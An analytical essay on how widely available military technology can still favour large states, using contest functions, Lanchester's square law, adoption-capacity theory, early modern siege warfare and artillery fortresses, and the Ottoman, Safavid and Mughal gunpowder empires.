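# Economies of scale and the centralization of power by widely available military technology

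## How a weapon anyone can copy can still favour the largest user

Rivals buy, copy or steal military technology, or invent it independently, so after some years most armies have a weapon that only one had at first. This spread has sometimes evened out the power of large and small states. In other periods it has favoured the large states, because using the technology well took money, factories, trained staffs or numbers that their smaller rivals did not have. Research on these effects draws on military history, the economics of conflict and political science on how innovations spread between armies.

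By the middle of the nineteenth century, every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph. Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, points out that the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them and project power quickly. Other armies then reorganized to do the same. Prussia's edge came more from organization than from size, so the case does not explain why large states should gain. But it shows that a state can have access to a technology without the means to use it, and size matters when those means are expensive.

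A diffused technology is one whose design or product many rival actors can obtain. A costly complement is something expensive that the technology needs to be effective, such as a shipyard or a trained general staff. Scale of use is how much of the technology an actor can put to work at once. Two states with identical access to a rifle may differ a hundredfold in their scale of use. Similarly, anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model, but some actors may have many more computers to run it on.

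### Three ways size can pay

The most familiar reason is a fixed cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a gun foundry costs 100 million to set up and each gun then costs 1 million to cast. A state that orders 100 guns pays 2 million per gun, while a state that orders 1,000 pays 1.1 million. This is an ordinary economy of scale, in which the cost per gun falls as output grows because the cost of the foundry is spread over more guns. A small state can avoid the higher cost if a foreign foundry will sell to it at a fair price, so the large state's advantage depends partly on who controls the export trade.

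A threshold puts smaller states at a greater disadvantage, because half the price of an aircraft carrier buys no carrier. Even a navy that can afford the ship may be unable to operate it. Horowitz notes that the Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. Economists use "minimum efficient size" to mean the smallest scale at which a producer avoids a crippling cost disadvantage, and the idea also applies to states and armies. Thresholds also differ in whether a state can reach them through gradual investment. Albert Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* quotes Horowitz's observation that a state can invest gradually in a nuclear programme and still end up with something that matters internationally, which is not true of a battleship or a carrier.

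Size can be an advantage even where every buyer pays the same price and no minimum applies. Success in war depends on strength relative to the enemy's, and in some contests a lead in resources brings a more than proportional lead in results.

A bigger budget is different from an economy of scale. A state with ten times its neighbour's revenue can buy ten times as many rifles at the same price, and it will probably win. But ten small states with the same combined revenue could buy just as many rifles. We can tell the two apart by imagining the large state divided into equal pieces, each spending its own share. If the pieces together can do as much as the whole did, the large state had an advantage of size but no economy of scale. Either advantage can help a large state absorb a small one, but the enlarged state is stronger than the combined strength of the states that formed it only where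 returns rise with size.

### The contest formula

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, analyses a formula that makes this precise. If one side commits resources r and the other commits s, the side with r wins with probability

p = r^m / (r^m + s^m)

The odds of victory equal the ratio of resources raised to the power m. Hirshleifer calls m the "mass effect parameter". In *Technologies of Conflict*, Jia and Skaperdas (2011) interpret m as a measure of how decisive or noisy a conflict is. As m approaches zero, the outcome becomes a lottery in which resources make no difference, and as m grows without limit, the side with more resources always wins.

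They also give a version for more than two contestants, in which each contestant's chance is its r^m divided by the sum of everyone's r^m. The table uses this version to run the cutting-up test with numbers. It sets a state with three units of resources against one rival with one unit, and then against three separate rivals with one unit each.

| m | Chance of winning against one rival | Chance of winning against three separate rivals |
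| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 63% | 37% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 75% |

In the right-hand column, the large state holds half of all the resources. With m = 1 it wins half the time, so its advantage is only proportional to its resources. With m = 2 it wins three times in four, and with m = 0.5 it wins less than half the time. The small states in this column each fight for themselves. If they could pool their forces perfectly, they would match the large state at three units to three, and its chance of winning would be 50% whatever the value of m. Alliances are therefore a substitute for size to the extent that allies act as one.

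The formula determines the odds of winning. With m = 2, tripling the resource ratio multiplies those odds by nine, but a probability cannot exceed 100%, so a side that is already well ahead gains less and less from further spending. Hirshleifer shows that increasing returns, if there are any, stop before the two sides are level. For m = 2, they last until the weaker side has about 58% of the stronger side's resources. A very small state therefore gains little from its first spending, much as if it had to reach a threshold before spending had any effect.

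Jia and Skaperdas report an interpretation of conflict by Fu and Lu in which effort produces independent attempts and only each side's best attempt counts. If every unit of resources produces one attempt, a side that makes three-quarters of the attempts has a three-quarters chance of making the best one. Returns are then proportional, which corresponds to an m of 1. For returns to be more than proportional, the units have to make one another more effective.

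Jia and Skaperdas also allow for an advantage of position by multiplying each side's term in the formula by a weight, so that a defender may count for more than its numbers. If the smaller side in a three-to-one fight has a weight of three, each side has a 50% chance of winning when m = 1, but the larger side still wins 75% of the time when m = 2. Good defences can therefore cancel the advantage of numbers when mass has a moderate effect, but leave much of that advantage in place when the effect is strong.

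Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited only some wars. It implies that a side committing nothing loses everything, however little its opponent commits. He expected it to fit open battlefields with full information and weapons that keep their effectiveness. He preferred a different formula for wars where there are refuges or where the victor tires. That formula uses the difference between the two sides' resources, and it lets even a side that does not fight keep some share.

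### Lanchester's square law

The contest formula takes m as given and does not explain where increasing returns come from. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester described one mechanism in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). With sword and shield, one man ordinarily fights one man, and surplus troops wait behind the line. With firearms, many can shoot at the same target. The smaller force then takes more fire per head than it can return, and the imbalance grows as that force shrinks.

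In the simplest version both sides are of equal quality, and each loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still shooting:

dB/dt = −kR and dR/dt = −kB

Here B and R are the numbers on the blue and red sides, and k is the rate at which one fighter puts enemies out of action. Dividing one equation by the other gives B dB = R dR, and integrating gives

B² − R² = constant

The difference between the squares of the two sides' numbers stays the same throughout the battle. If 3,000 fighters meet 1,000 of equal quality, the difference is 9,000,000 − 1,000,000 = 8,000,000. When the last of the 1,000 falls, the larger side has √8,000,000 survivors, or about 2,828, so it has lost 172. In a series of one-to-one duels, it would have lost about 1,000. If it had brought 6,000 fighters to the same battle, it would have lost only 84, so each further increase in numbers reduces the losses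 it takes to win.

Under Lanchester's square law, an army's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each fighter multiplied by the square of the number of fighters, so an army outnumbered three to one needs fighters nine times as effective to match its enemy. Lanchester illustrated this with a machine-gunner who can do as much damage to a target as sixteen riflemen. Under the law, it takes 250 such gunners to replace 1,000 riflemen, not the 63 or so that dividing by sixteen would suggest. This is because the enemy concentrates on each gunner the fire it would otherwise have spread over four riflemen, so each gunner lasts a quarter as long.

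By the same arithmetic, dividing an army weakens it. Lanchester gave the example of an army of 50,000 facing two armies of 40,000 and 30,000. If it fights them one after the other, the two sides are equal, because 50,000² = 40,000² + 30,000². If the two armies join first, they are nearly twice as strong as the army of 50,000. Niall MacKay's *Lanchester combat models* (2006) gives an example in which one side has twice the numbers and the other has three times the quality. The larger side wins unless the smaller side can split it in half and fight the halves in turn, in which case the smaller side wins with nearly 60% of its force intact.

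(The square in Lanchester's law should not be confused with m = 2 in the contest formula. Lanchester's model has no chance in it, and the stronger side always wins. Hirshleifer accordingly treats it as the limiting case in which m goes to infinity.)

Lanchester's square law assumes that every fighter can aim at any enemy and switch to a new target when one falls. He recognized that it doesn't hold when gunners fire into an area without seeing individual targets. They hit more people when the area is crowded, so a larger force loses more people to the same fire, and strength is proportional to numbers rather than to their square. The law also fails when the smaller force is hidden or entrenched, or when the armies fight in a narrow pass where most of the larger one cannot use its weapons. He thought battle fleets came closest to meeting the law's assumption and expected aircraft to behave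 similarly.

Lanchester seems to have been wrong about aircraft. Horwood, MacKay and Price, writing in the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*, examined data from several air campaigns and found a consistent asymmetry between attack and defence, but no tactical square law. The model does little better on land. MacKay reports that it fits the tank battle of Kursk and the Ardennes campaign poorly, and suggests that good data tend to come from strings of small engagements instead of the general mêlée that the equations describe. According to the Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018), force ratios predicted victory poorly in both sets of battles it considers.

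Jia and Skaperdas summarize a study by Rotte and Schmidt which found that numerical superiority has remained important in battles since 1600. Its estimated effect was modest, however. A one-point rise in the force ratio increased the attacker's chance of success by about 5 percentage points, compared with 45 points for superior leadership. The leadership figure is somewhat suspect because the historians who graded the commanders already knew who had won. Jia and Skaperdas also stress that few studies have tested contest formulas on battle data.

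The square law therefore predicts particular battles poorly, but it helps explain why larger numbers can give a more than proportional advantage: many weapons can attack the same target at the same time. Longer range and better spotting make this easier, while concealment, dispersal and bottlenecks make it harder.

### Adoption-capacity theory

So far we have assumed that every army can use the weapon it holds. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) examines which armies can. His adoption-capacity theory concerns military innovations, meaning new ways of applying force, not just new devices, and it rests on two variables.

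Financial intensity, the cost of adopting an innovation, depends on the unit price of the hardware and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. Commercial demand spreads a technology faster. Merchants' demand for quick freight led to dense railway networks in many countries, which made a lead in railways hard to keep. Stealth technology has no such civilian market, and only a few countries have it.

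Organizational capital is the capacity to change how a force recruits, trains and fights. An innovation requires a lot of it when adopting the innovation disrupts what the organization sees as its main task or threatens the standing of its elite. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was committed to its battleships and saw the carrier mainly as a base for spotter planes. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield.

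High costs and the need to reorganize favour different actors. When an innovation is expensive but requires little reorganization, Horowitz expects few to adopt it and rich states to gain. His example is nuclear weapons, which in his account widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else, although falling costs later allowed some newcomers to acquire them. When the main obstacle is reorganization, bureaucracy often holds back the richest states, and smaller or younger actors may overtake them. Carrier warfare requires both heavy spending and extensive reorganization. Most navies did not attempt it and invested in submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter it, while others relied on an ally for protection.

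Financial intensity is much easier to measure than organizational capital. Horowitz used a terrorist group's age as a proxy for its rigidity. In an H-Diplo/ISSF exchange, Andrea and Mauro Gilli object that age is a poor proxy and that size would be a better one. If they are right, this complicates the case for economies of scale, because larger groups would have more money for an innovation but would also be more rigid, and so likely to waste it.

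The theory is also limited in scope. YRIS's *Book Review* summarizes its outcome of interest as whether a state adopts an innovation. Two states can both count as adopters even if one fields ten times as much as the other. Fixed costs and the contest formula explain that difference better.

### Centralization between states and within them

Power can centralize between states, shifting from many small states to a few large ones, or within a state, shifting from nobles, towns or citizens to the central government. The same mechanisms can drive both, because the contestants in the formula may be two kingdoms or a king and a rebellious duke, and the cost of a foundry can exclude either a small principality or a great landowner.

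Power need not centralize within states and among them at the same time. Suppose the minimum efficient size for some weapon is more than any nobleman can afford, but a modest kingdom can afford it. Each king then gains power over his own nobles, and the number of kingdoms may not change. If the minimum rises beyond what the modest kingdom can afford, its ruler may still be supreme at home but have to find a protector, join a larger state or risk conquest.

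## Siege guns and artillery fortresses in Europe, 1450–1650

A medieval nobleman with a sound stone castle could defy his king for months. In *Collections*, the historian Bret Devereaux (2021) counts castles among the causes of Europe's political fragmentation. Castle builders worried mainly about attackers climbing over the walls, so they built them high, which on a given budget meant building them thin. Even so, catapults seldom breached such walls and were more useful for knocking off battlements and towers before an assault with ladders.

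### How cannon brought down high walls

The first European cannon did no more damage than catapults. Douglas Peifer, in *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650*, describes the improvements that changed this. The price of gunpowder fell by half in the last decades of the fourteenth century. Gun founders learned that longer barrels gave more range and accuracy, and in the 1420s powder makers learned to form powder into grains, which made it stronger and helped it keep longer. Early large guns such as Mons Meg weighed more than five tons and fired 549-pound stone balls, but armies could hardly move them. By the late fifteenth century, smaller guns firing iron shot travelled on wheeled carriages, and a besieger could aim several at the same stretch of wall.

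Charles VII of France retook Normandy quickly in 1449–50, and the threat of bombardment alone was sometimes enough to make a garrison surrender. Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain brought almost 180 siege guns against the strongholds of Granada in the 1480s. In October 1494 Charles VIII of France reached the Italian fortress of Mordano, which might have been expected to delay him for weeks. He sacked it the next day, and Florence promptly surrendered.

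These successes took many guns and a lot of powder. According to Devereaux, the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II fired some 5,000 shots at Constantinople in 1453 and used about 55,000 pounds of powder. A baron might buy a cannon, but few barons could have afforded a siege on that scale.

Siege guns gave attackers the advantage over walls only briefly, from about 1450 to 1530 according to Ayton and Price in *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective*. They note that Europe also had an exceptional number of pitched battles in those years, presumably because armies had less to gain from staying behind walls.

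### The artillery fortress

Italian engineers first patched up old walls and then developed a new kind, a thick bank of earth faced with brick or stone. The cannonballs of the time were solid and did not explode, and earth absorbs their impact where masonry cracks. But an earth bank has to be wide at the base, so the same labour produces a much lower wall, which is easier to climb.

Builders countered the ladders with a wide ditch and the angled bastion, a gun platform that juts out from the wall and usually has five sides. An ordinary tower leaves a patch of ground at its foot that no defender can hit, but the bastion's shape removes that blind spot. Guns in the sides of each bastion fire along the wall towards the next one, so attackers who reached the ditch were crowded together under fire from two directions. In Lanchester's terms, a small garrison could concentrate its fire on them while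 most of the besieging army could not join the fight.

Many books call this design the *trace italienne*. In *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, Geoffrey Parker (2022) admits that he seems to have coined the phrase in 1972, believing it was an early modern term, and he now wants historians to drop it. "Artillery fortress" is also clearer.

An army could no longer batter a hole in a fortress of this kind and storm it. It had to surround the town and starve it, which meant digging siege works beyond the range of the defenders' guns, guarding them against a relief force, and staying for months. The University of Oregon's *Was there a Military Revolution in Sixteenth- and Seventeenth-Century Europe?* puts the ring of siege works at 's-Hertogenbosch in 1629 at 40 kilometres and the besieging army at 25,000 men. That is one man for every 1.6 metres, if the whole army were on the line at once.

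An invader could not safely march past a fortress either, because the garrison would come out behind him and cut his supplies. Holding captured territory also required soldiers. The same course page puts the forces of Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden in 1631 at 183,000 men, of whom 62,000 were in 98 garrisons in Germany. His main field army had 20,000 men, about 11% of the total.

### What spread and what stayed expensive

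The people who made and fired guns spread knowledge of them as they travelled. Founders cast bronze cannon in much the same way as church bells, and they sold their services widely. German and Hungarian craftsmen, for example, cast the guns that Mehmed used against Constantinople. By 1500 every major European state had powerful artillery.

Fortress design spread in a similar way, through travelling engineers and printed manuals such as the one Simon Stevin published at Leiden in 1594. The republic of Siena had some of the best military architects in Italy, but in *L'organizzazione militare della repubblica di Siena, 1524-1555*, a study of the city's archives, Jacopo Pessina (2022) finds very few strongholds built fully to the new design.

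Siena built some of its fortifications of earth partly because it was cheaper than brick. The largest brick bastion that the architect Baldassarre Peruzzi built at Siena cost 2,000 scudi, while a smaller one of earth and timber at the port of Talamone cost 50. Pessina argues that earth stopped cannonballs as well as brick did, and that Siena chose it deliberately. But earthworks did not last. The one at Talamone was built after November 1526, and by August 1529 rain had rotted its timbers and brought it down.

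Rome is the standard example of a masonry scheme too expensive to finish. The usual account is that the papacy planned 18 bastions and gave up after a single one had cost 44,000 ducats. *Rome, the Bastion of the Colonnella, historical and conservation notes* (Bellanca 2019) uses payment records to confirm the outline of this account, but not the number 18. Work began in autumn 1537 and stopped in September 1539, and Pope Paul III cut the plan back to the Borgo, the district beside the Vatican, because of the expense.

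The price is much less certain. Bellanca quotes 440,000 ducats, raised by a tax on grain, for two bastions. That is 220,000 each, five times the 44,000 usually given. Ducats and scudi were gold coins of roughly similar value, so even 44,000 would be more than twenty times the price of Peruzzi's largest bastion at Siena. The lower figure is easier to believe, but either would explain why the pope stopped.

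Walls normally bring an economy of scale. A square town with sides twice as long encloses four times the area but needs only twice the wall, so at the same density each household pays half as much. But sixteenth-century Rome had also inherited the walls of an ancient capital, with a far smaller population to pay for them.

Soldiers cost more than walls. Ayton and Price consider pay by far the largest expense of war in this period, and long sieges multiplied it. Pessina puts a Sienese infantryman's pay at 3 scudi a month, plus a tenth for the captain. The emperor Charles V besieged Metz in 1552 with 55,000 men. At the Sienese rate, they would have cost about 180,000 scudi a month, counting them all as infantry. The most Siena's treasury is known to have spent in a year is 70,000 scudi.

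### Roberts, Parker and the growth of armies

Michael Roberts started the modern debate with a lecture in Belfast in 1955. He argued that a "military revolution" took place between 1560 and 1660, and that it began with tactics. Maurice of Nassau in the Netherlands, and later Gustavus Adolphus, arranged their infantry in lines that fired in volleys. Volley fire required drill, and rulers kept the drilled men on as standing armies because it was wasteful to dismiss them after paying for their training. Reliable troops made more ambitious strategies possible, with several armies campaigning at once. Those strategies required many more soldiers, and paying for them made war a heavier burden on society and a harder task for governments.

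In *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660*, Parker (1976) accepted that armies had grown enormously but rejected this explanation. Italian states had kept professional standing armies in the fifteenth century, and Spanish infantry already served in small, uniform companies by the 1560s. Armies also grew too early to fit Roberts's account. Charles V besieged Metz before Maurice was born, and Spain's Army of Flanders had 86,000 men in 1574, when Maurice was six.

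Parker attributes the growth of armies to two earlier changes. The first was the victories of Swiss pikemen in the 1470s, which showed that foot soldiers could beat armoured cavalry. Knights were scarce and expensive, while a pikeman's equipment cost little more than a week of his wages, so rulers could now raise very large armies. The second was the spread of artillery fortresses. Rulers had no pressing reason to raise such large armies until the 1530s, when they had to surround towns defended by these fortresses.

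Parker's estimates of the soldiers in each state's pay include these:

| | 1470s | 1550s | 1590s | 1630s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish monarchy | 20,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| France | 40,000 | 50,000 | 80,000 | 150,000 |
| England | 25,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | – |
| Dutch Republic | – | – | 20,000 | 50,000 |

Ayton and Price warn that all troop figures from this period need some scepticism. Still, the English row fits Parker's argument rather well. England built few artillery fortresses, and its army hardly grew in more than a century. (It was also an island, which may be the better explanation.)

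The timing of army growth elsewhere is harder to explain by fortresses alone. By Parker's own account, armies stopped growing after the first increase and did not expand again for about four decades, until the 1580s. Yet fortresses kept spreading in those years. The Netherlands had 15 new bastions by 1544 and about 43 kilometres of modern defences by 1572. Parker argues that no government yet had the organization to mobilize, pay and supply a larger force, and he finds that the later waves of growth coincided with administrative reform.

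Other historians, whose case Peifer finds persuasive, put more weight on rising population, expanding economies, dynastic ambition and American silver. John Lynn has even argued, from the French case, that fortresses could reduce the number of soldiers a state needed. According to Pessina's summary of Lynn's work, the engineer Vauban's late seventeenth-century line of frontier fortresses let France defend itself with fewer men, for about 17% of the budget.

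I think the part of Parker's argument about sieges is right. Fortresses gave an advantage to attackers who could feed 50,000 men through a winter, but they didn't provide the money to do it, so only rulers with enough fiscal capacity could benefit.

### Did states have to be larger to survive?

The economic historian Richard Bean argued in "War and the Birth of the Nation State" (1973) that the new warfare raised the minimum efficient size of a state, so that small principalities became too weak to defend themselves and large kingdoms replaced them.

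Siege guns plausibly helped centralize power in the decades after 1450. A small ruler's walls had lost much of their value against them, and he could not afford a siege train of his own. Devereaux notes that states consolidated to a remarkable degree between 1450 and 1550, and that the process reinforced itself because a larger state could pay for more guns. He also warns against attributing all of this consolidation to gunpowder.

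After about 1530, Bean's argument has to distinguish conquest from survival. Conquering a fortified neighbour took a much larger state than before, because the attacker had to maintain a siege army for months. But the minimum size needed to survive may have fallen, because a good fortress gives the defender more weight in the contest formula than its numbers alone would.

Judith Hook argued in 1977 that Siena, by contrast, ruined itself by building modern fortifications, and Parker later repeated the claim. On this view, the republic had no money left for an army when Charles V and Cosimo de' Medici, the duke of Florence, attacked, and it lost its independence in April 1555.

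Pessina's accounts show that Siena could not have paid for an army the size of the one France funded in 1554, even if it had built no fortifications. In 1552 and 1553 the larger grants for fortification were 4,000 ducats each for Chiusi and Montalcino and 1,000 for Lucignano, while many other places received 100 scudi or less. The king of France, Siena's ally, paid for almost the entire war. In April 1554 alone he sent 80,000 scudi for soldiers' wages, more than Siena's treasury is known to have spent in any year.

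Pessina perhaps makes the fortresses sound a little too cheap. He also reports that the official in charge of the city walls had about 15,000 scudi to spend in 1528, more than a fifth of the highest annual spending on record. The government minted copper coins to help pay for Peruzzi's bastions, and a chronicler complained of the trouble they caused. So fortification did strain Siena in the late 1520s, but that was a generation before the city fell.

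The end of the war shows that walls could protect a small state from assault but not from starvation. On 2 August 1554 the French and Sienese field army suffered a heavy defeat while retreating. History of War's *Battle of Marciano, 2 August 1554* explains that this allowed the imperial commander to concentrate on Siena. Every attempt to take the city by force failed. It held out for almost nine months and surrendered because it had run out of food.

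Historians draw opposite lessons from cases like this. Thomas Arnold studied the Gonzaga rulers of Mantua and Monferrato between 1530 and 1630 and concluded that fortresses made up for a small state's shortage of soldiers and of money for mercenaries. David Parrott, in *The Utility of Fortifications in Early Modern Europe*, replies that a fortress was effective only if a field army came to relieve it. Minor princes could not afford such an army, and in his view they built fortresses largely to look powerful.

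Both are partly right, as the Gonzaga lands show. In 1630 imperial troops captured and sacked Mantua, while the citadel of Casale in Monferrato held out with a French garrison. A fortress gave a small state time, which helped a great deal if a larger power had a reason to come to its aid, but without such an ally the fortress mostly delayed surrender.

The Dutch revolt is a more serious problem for Bean's argument. A few small provinces rebelled against Philip II of Spain, the ruler with the largest army in western Europe. Even a complete victory in the field did not force a well-defended town to surrender, and after 1572 Spain had to starve out the towns of Holland and Zeeland one by one or leave them alone. Spain had 86,000 men in Flanders in 1574. It suspended payment on its debts the next year, and again in 1596 and 1607.

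But the Dutch Republic supported a large army despite its small territory. Parker's table lists 50,000 Dutch soldiers in the 1630s, while according to the University of Oregon page, the Dutch needed 128,877 in 1629 just to defend their fortresses. These figures are hard to reconcile, but either is very large for a country of fewer than two million people. The Dutch could pay for such an army because they were rich and taxed themselves heavily. If Bean's minimum is a level of revenue rather than an area of land, the Dutch Republic was well above it.

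The case that artillery centralized power among states is strong for the years when siege guns had the advantage and mixed after that. By 1559 France and Spain dominated most of Italy, and Pessina counts only Venice and the papacy, and to some extent Genoa and Florence, as still really independent. Yet tiny Lucca also kept its liberty. He credits its leaders with settling their quarrels and staying on good terms with the emperor, which the Sienese failed to do. Artillery fortresses made it very expensive for the great powers to absorb one another and left many of the weakest states dependent on a protector.

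### Kings, nobles and towns

Inside a kingdom the balance was different, because the king's opponent was often a single nobleman with one old castle. Ayton and Price think that siege trains contributed in no small degree to the growth of royal authority in the later fifteenth century. The dukes of Burgundy used theirs to tighten their hold on Flanders and the Low Countries. (Ottoman, Safavid and Mughal rulers assembled large trains as well.)

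Kelly DeVries, a historian of medieval technology, objects that kings had no monopoly on guns, and he is right that towns and nobles owned them too. Peifer describes how free cities in Germany and Italy acquired cannon before monarchs did. Nobles could also obtain the new fortifications. Peruzzi modernized the private castle of Montepò, near Scansano in Sienese territory, in the late 1520s. When Roberto Sergardi bought it in 1546, the contract barred Sienese officials from prosecuting its residents without his permission.

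A town could defend itself with the cannon on its walls, but a siege train could move from one rebel to the next, and Peifer notes that few rebellious towns could match the Burgundian train. DeVries's evidence is therefore a reason to doubt that kings won because only they had guns, but they may still have won because they could bring more guns to one place. Where the roads were too poor for heavy artillery, this advantage was limited and old castles kept some of their value.

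An artillery fortress helped whoever held it. In 1550 the imperial authorities began building a citadel at Siena to control the citizens. Two years later the citizens expelled the garrison and started to pull the citadel down, but French officers stopped them because they wanted to use the remaining walls to defend the city. Philip II had to besiege towns in his own provinces that used their fortifications against him.

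Taxation probably did more than artillery to concentrate power within states. War took more than 75% of Spanish government spending in the 1570s and about 90% of England's in the 1650s. Ayton and Price describe how rulers took control of taxes away from representative assemblies and hired officials to collect them. The pressure for money could also weaken rulers. In Spain it led to the Catalan revolt of 1640. In England the crown could not pay for even a small war against the Scots at the end of the 1630s, and that war set off the collapse of royal government. The need for revenue was hard to escape, but states could meet it without a king. The Dutch supported the enormous cost of the new warfare and kept their traditional political freedoms.

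## Gunpowder states in Asia

In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, three large Muslim empires grew up in Asia, where artillery fortresses were much rarer than in Europe. The Ottomans ruled the Balkans, Anatolia and much of the Arab world from Constantinople, the Safavids ruled Iran, and the Mughals came to rule most of India. The University of Chicago historians Marshall Hodgson and William McNeill made "gunpowder empires" the usual name for them.

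McNeill's *The Age of Gunpowder Empires, 1450-1800* argues that siege guns, which gave kings an advantage in fifteenth-century Europe, could also be used to build empires. Armies struggled to feed themselves for long in hostile country, so a defeated lord could often outlast them behind his walls. A ruler who monopolized siege guns could break down those walls and unite a large territory.

No one managed this in western Europe. McNeill points out that the best gun founders of the 1470s lived in the lands of the duke of Burgundy, which France and the Habsburgs divided after he died in 1477. He speculates that a single ruler who had kept control of the Low Countries for a generation might have dominated the continent.

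Russia is perhaps the simplest example of artillery centralizing power. Ivan III of Moscow (1462–1505) acquired a few siege guns and soon conquered almost all the other Russian principalities. Heavy artillery is expensive to move, but Russia's rivers made transport unusually cheap. Barges could carry the guns to nearly every stronghold, and sleighs could haul them overland in winter.

### The Ottomans and their paid infantry

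The Ottomans could hire foreign founders to cast their guns, but maintaining a permanent force that could use them was harder. The sultan's household included the Janissaries, an infantry corps of slaves recruited mainly from Christian villages in the Balkans. McNeill thinks they may have used more handguns in the sixteenth century than any other force in the world.

At Chaldiran in 1514, the Ottomans defeated the cavalry of the Safavid shah. They hitched their wagons together as a barrier against horsemen and placed light field guns in the gaps. But most Ottoman soldiers were landholding cavalrymen who fought with bows and served under the governors of their districts. McNeill argues that they reported for duty each year because they knew the sultan's household troops, including the Janissaries, could crush a provincial revolt. The Janissaries and the guns therefore helped to hold the army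 together, though they made up only a small part of it.

The Ottoman army's range was limited because it assembled near Constantinople in spring and dispersed in autumn. When it reached Vienna in 1529, it had too little time left to starve the city out or bring up heavy siege guns, and it went home after a few weeks.

Handguns also became a burden on the central government. As infantry grew more important, the sultans enlarged the Janissary corps, but they had less money to pay it because of inflation and because provincial magnates kept tax revenue for themselves. The government therefore let Janissaries earn a living in the towns between campaigns. According to McNeill, the Janissaries, who still had their guns, merged with the artisans, resisted drill and stopped obeying the sultan.

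### Why artillery mattered less in Iran

The Safavids had guns long before the reign of Shah Abbas I (1587–1629). Mohebbi (1999) reports in the *Encyclopaedia Iranica* that Persian founders made about fifty cannon between 1514 and 1523, following an Ottoman model. According to Haneda, a historian of the Safavid army, the Safavids began to form a corps of gunners and arquebusiers (soldiers with early handguns) in 1516, two years after Chaldiran. These accounts contradict McNeill, who describes the Safavids as entirely traditional in military matters until Abbas imported guns with the help of two English adventurers.

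Yet the army changed little. Haneda describes a review held when Shah Tahmasp was 16, at which 84,900 of the 105,800 men present belonged to tribes. Only three or four thousand were arquebusiers, or about 3–4% of the total. (Haneda considers the total exaggerated, and it includes clerics and officials.)

Michael Axworthy's *A History of Iran* (2016) describes firearms as additions to an older style of cavalry warfare. Geography explains part of this. Iran had poor roads and no navigable rivers, and most of its cities had either no walls or old, crumbling ones. Wikiwand's *Defensive walls in Safavid Iran*, which draws on the historian Rudi Matthee, adds that few of the Safavids' enemies used firearms effectively, so the shahs had little reason to build better walls. Siege guns were also of little use against nomadic chiefs, who could ride away. The Encyclopaedia Iranica puts nomads at between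 a third and a half of the population.

Abbas came closest to the pattern McNeill describes. He built up artillery and infantry at court to offset the cavalry of the tribal chiefs, and used these forces to capture borderlands from the Ottomans. His successors could not maintain this balance. McNeill blames religious and social prejudice and the difficulty of importing and paying for guns. Paying for them was probably the greater difficulty, since Mohebbi finds that by the late sixteenth century Persians routinely made cannon, sometimes casting them on the spot during a siege. McNeill doubts that the Safavid state should count as a gunpowder empire.

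### Siege guns, horses and bargains in Mughal India

Babur, the first Mughal emperor, invaded northern India in 1526 and defeated the Lodi sultans. The Lodis and several other Indian states had already used firearms for 50 to 75 years, according to research by the historian Iqtidar Alam Khan cited in *Introduction of Gun And Gun Powder in India* (Rezavi, Blast from the Past, 2021). This research contradicts popular accounts, which often credit Babur's victory to guns that his enemies had never seen.

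Babur did use artillery well. He employed artisans to cast siege guns where he needed them, so that enemies who lost to his cavalry could not take refuge in a fort. But this did not secure his conquests, and rivals drove his son Humayun out of India a few years after Babur's death in 1530.

The Mughal Empire became stable under Akbar (1556–1605), who assembled a large imperial artillery park. He also made tax collection regular and came to terms with Hindu landowners and warriors. McNeill argues for the importance of guns by comparing the Mughals with earlier dynasties. Invaders from the north had repeatedly conquered northern India with cavalry, and many of their regimes had decayed within a generation or two. The Mughals kept an effective central government until after 1707 and extended it over almost the whole of India, which only one earlier empire had done. The comparison suggests that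 guns mattered, but Akbar's tax collection and his agreements with Hindu landowners and warriors could explain much of the difference.

Mughal artillery worked best in flat country. Dragging siege guns up to forts on steep heights was so difficult that the Mughals never held the hills securely. The army also relied heavily on support workers. *What is military labour?*, an article on Mughal logistics, argues that these workers contributed to the empire's expansion and should be counted as military labour.

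Horses were at least as important as guns. Richards, in *The Mughal Empire*, calls heavy cavalry the Mughal armies' main striking arm. Charney, in *Military Technology and Mughal Warfare in the South Asian Context*, credits the early conquests to firearms and mounted archers together. Horses bred poorly in the Indian climate, so armies had to import them from the north, and McNeill considers control of that supply strategically vital. The horse trade may therefore have favoured the Mughals much as siege guns did.

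The emperors did not monopolize firearms even within their own army. Richards explains that nobles recruited and equipped most of the heavy cavalry and also employed skilled musketeers. The emperor had to keep these nobles loyal, which he did largely by sharing revenue and office with them. *Zamīndārs* (Chatterjee 2020) uses surviving grants to show how one family of landholders accumulated land, tax rights and offices in return for military, fiscal and administrative service. The military history site Weapons and Warfare describes Mughal expansion as largely a process of bringing local rulers, such as the rajahs of Amber and Jodhpur, into the ruling class.

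Pratyay Nath, in *Was Mughal Warfare Early Modern?* (2022), objects to explaining all this by gunpowder. He argues that historians have judged Indian warfare by European standards, which has led some to see a sudden break in the sixteenth century and others to see no change for 700 years. Nath thinks the Mughals changed warfare considerably, in how they adapted, organized and managed their armies as well as in their weapons.

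The best-supported claim about Mughal siege guns is that they made it harder for a defeated lord to hold out in the plains, which made the emperor's offer of a place in the empire more attractive. The guns do not explain how the Mughals won their battles or why so many lords stayed loyal afterwards.

### Muskets in the villages

Mughal emperors ruled a population that was already armed. Weapons and Warfare cites D. H. A. Kolff, a historian of the Indian peasantry, who showed that peasant men normally knew how to handle weapons and often served as soldiers far from home. Both the emperor and his rivals could therefore recruit from the peasantry, and villagers could resist tax collectors.

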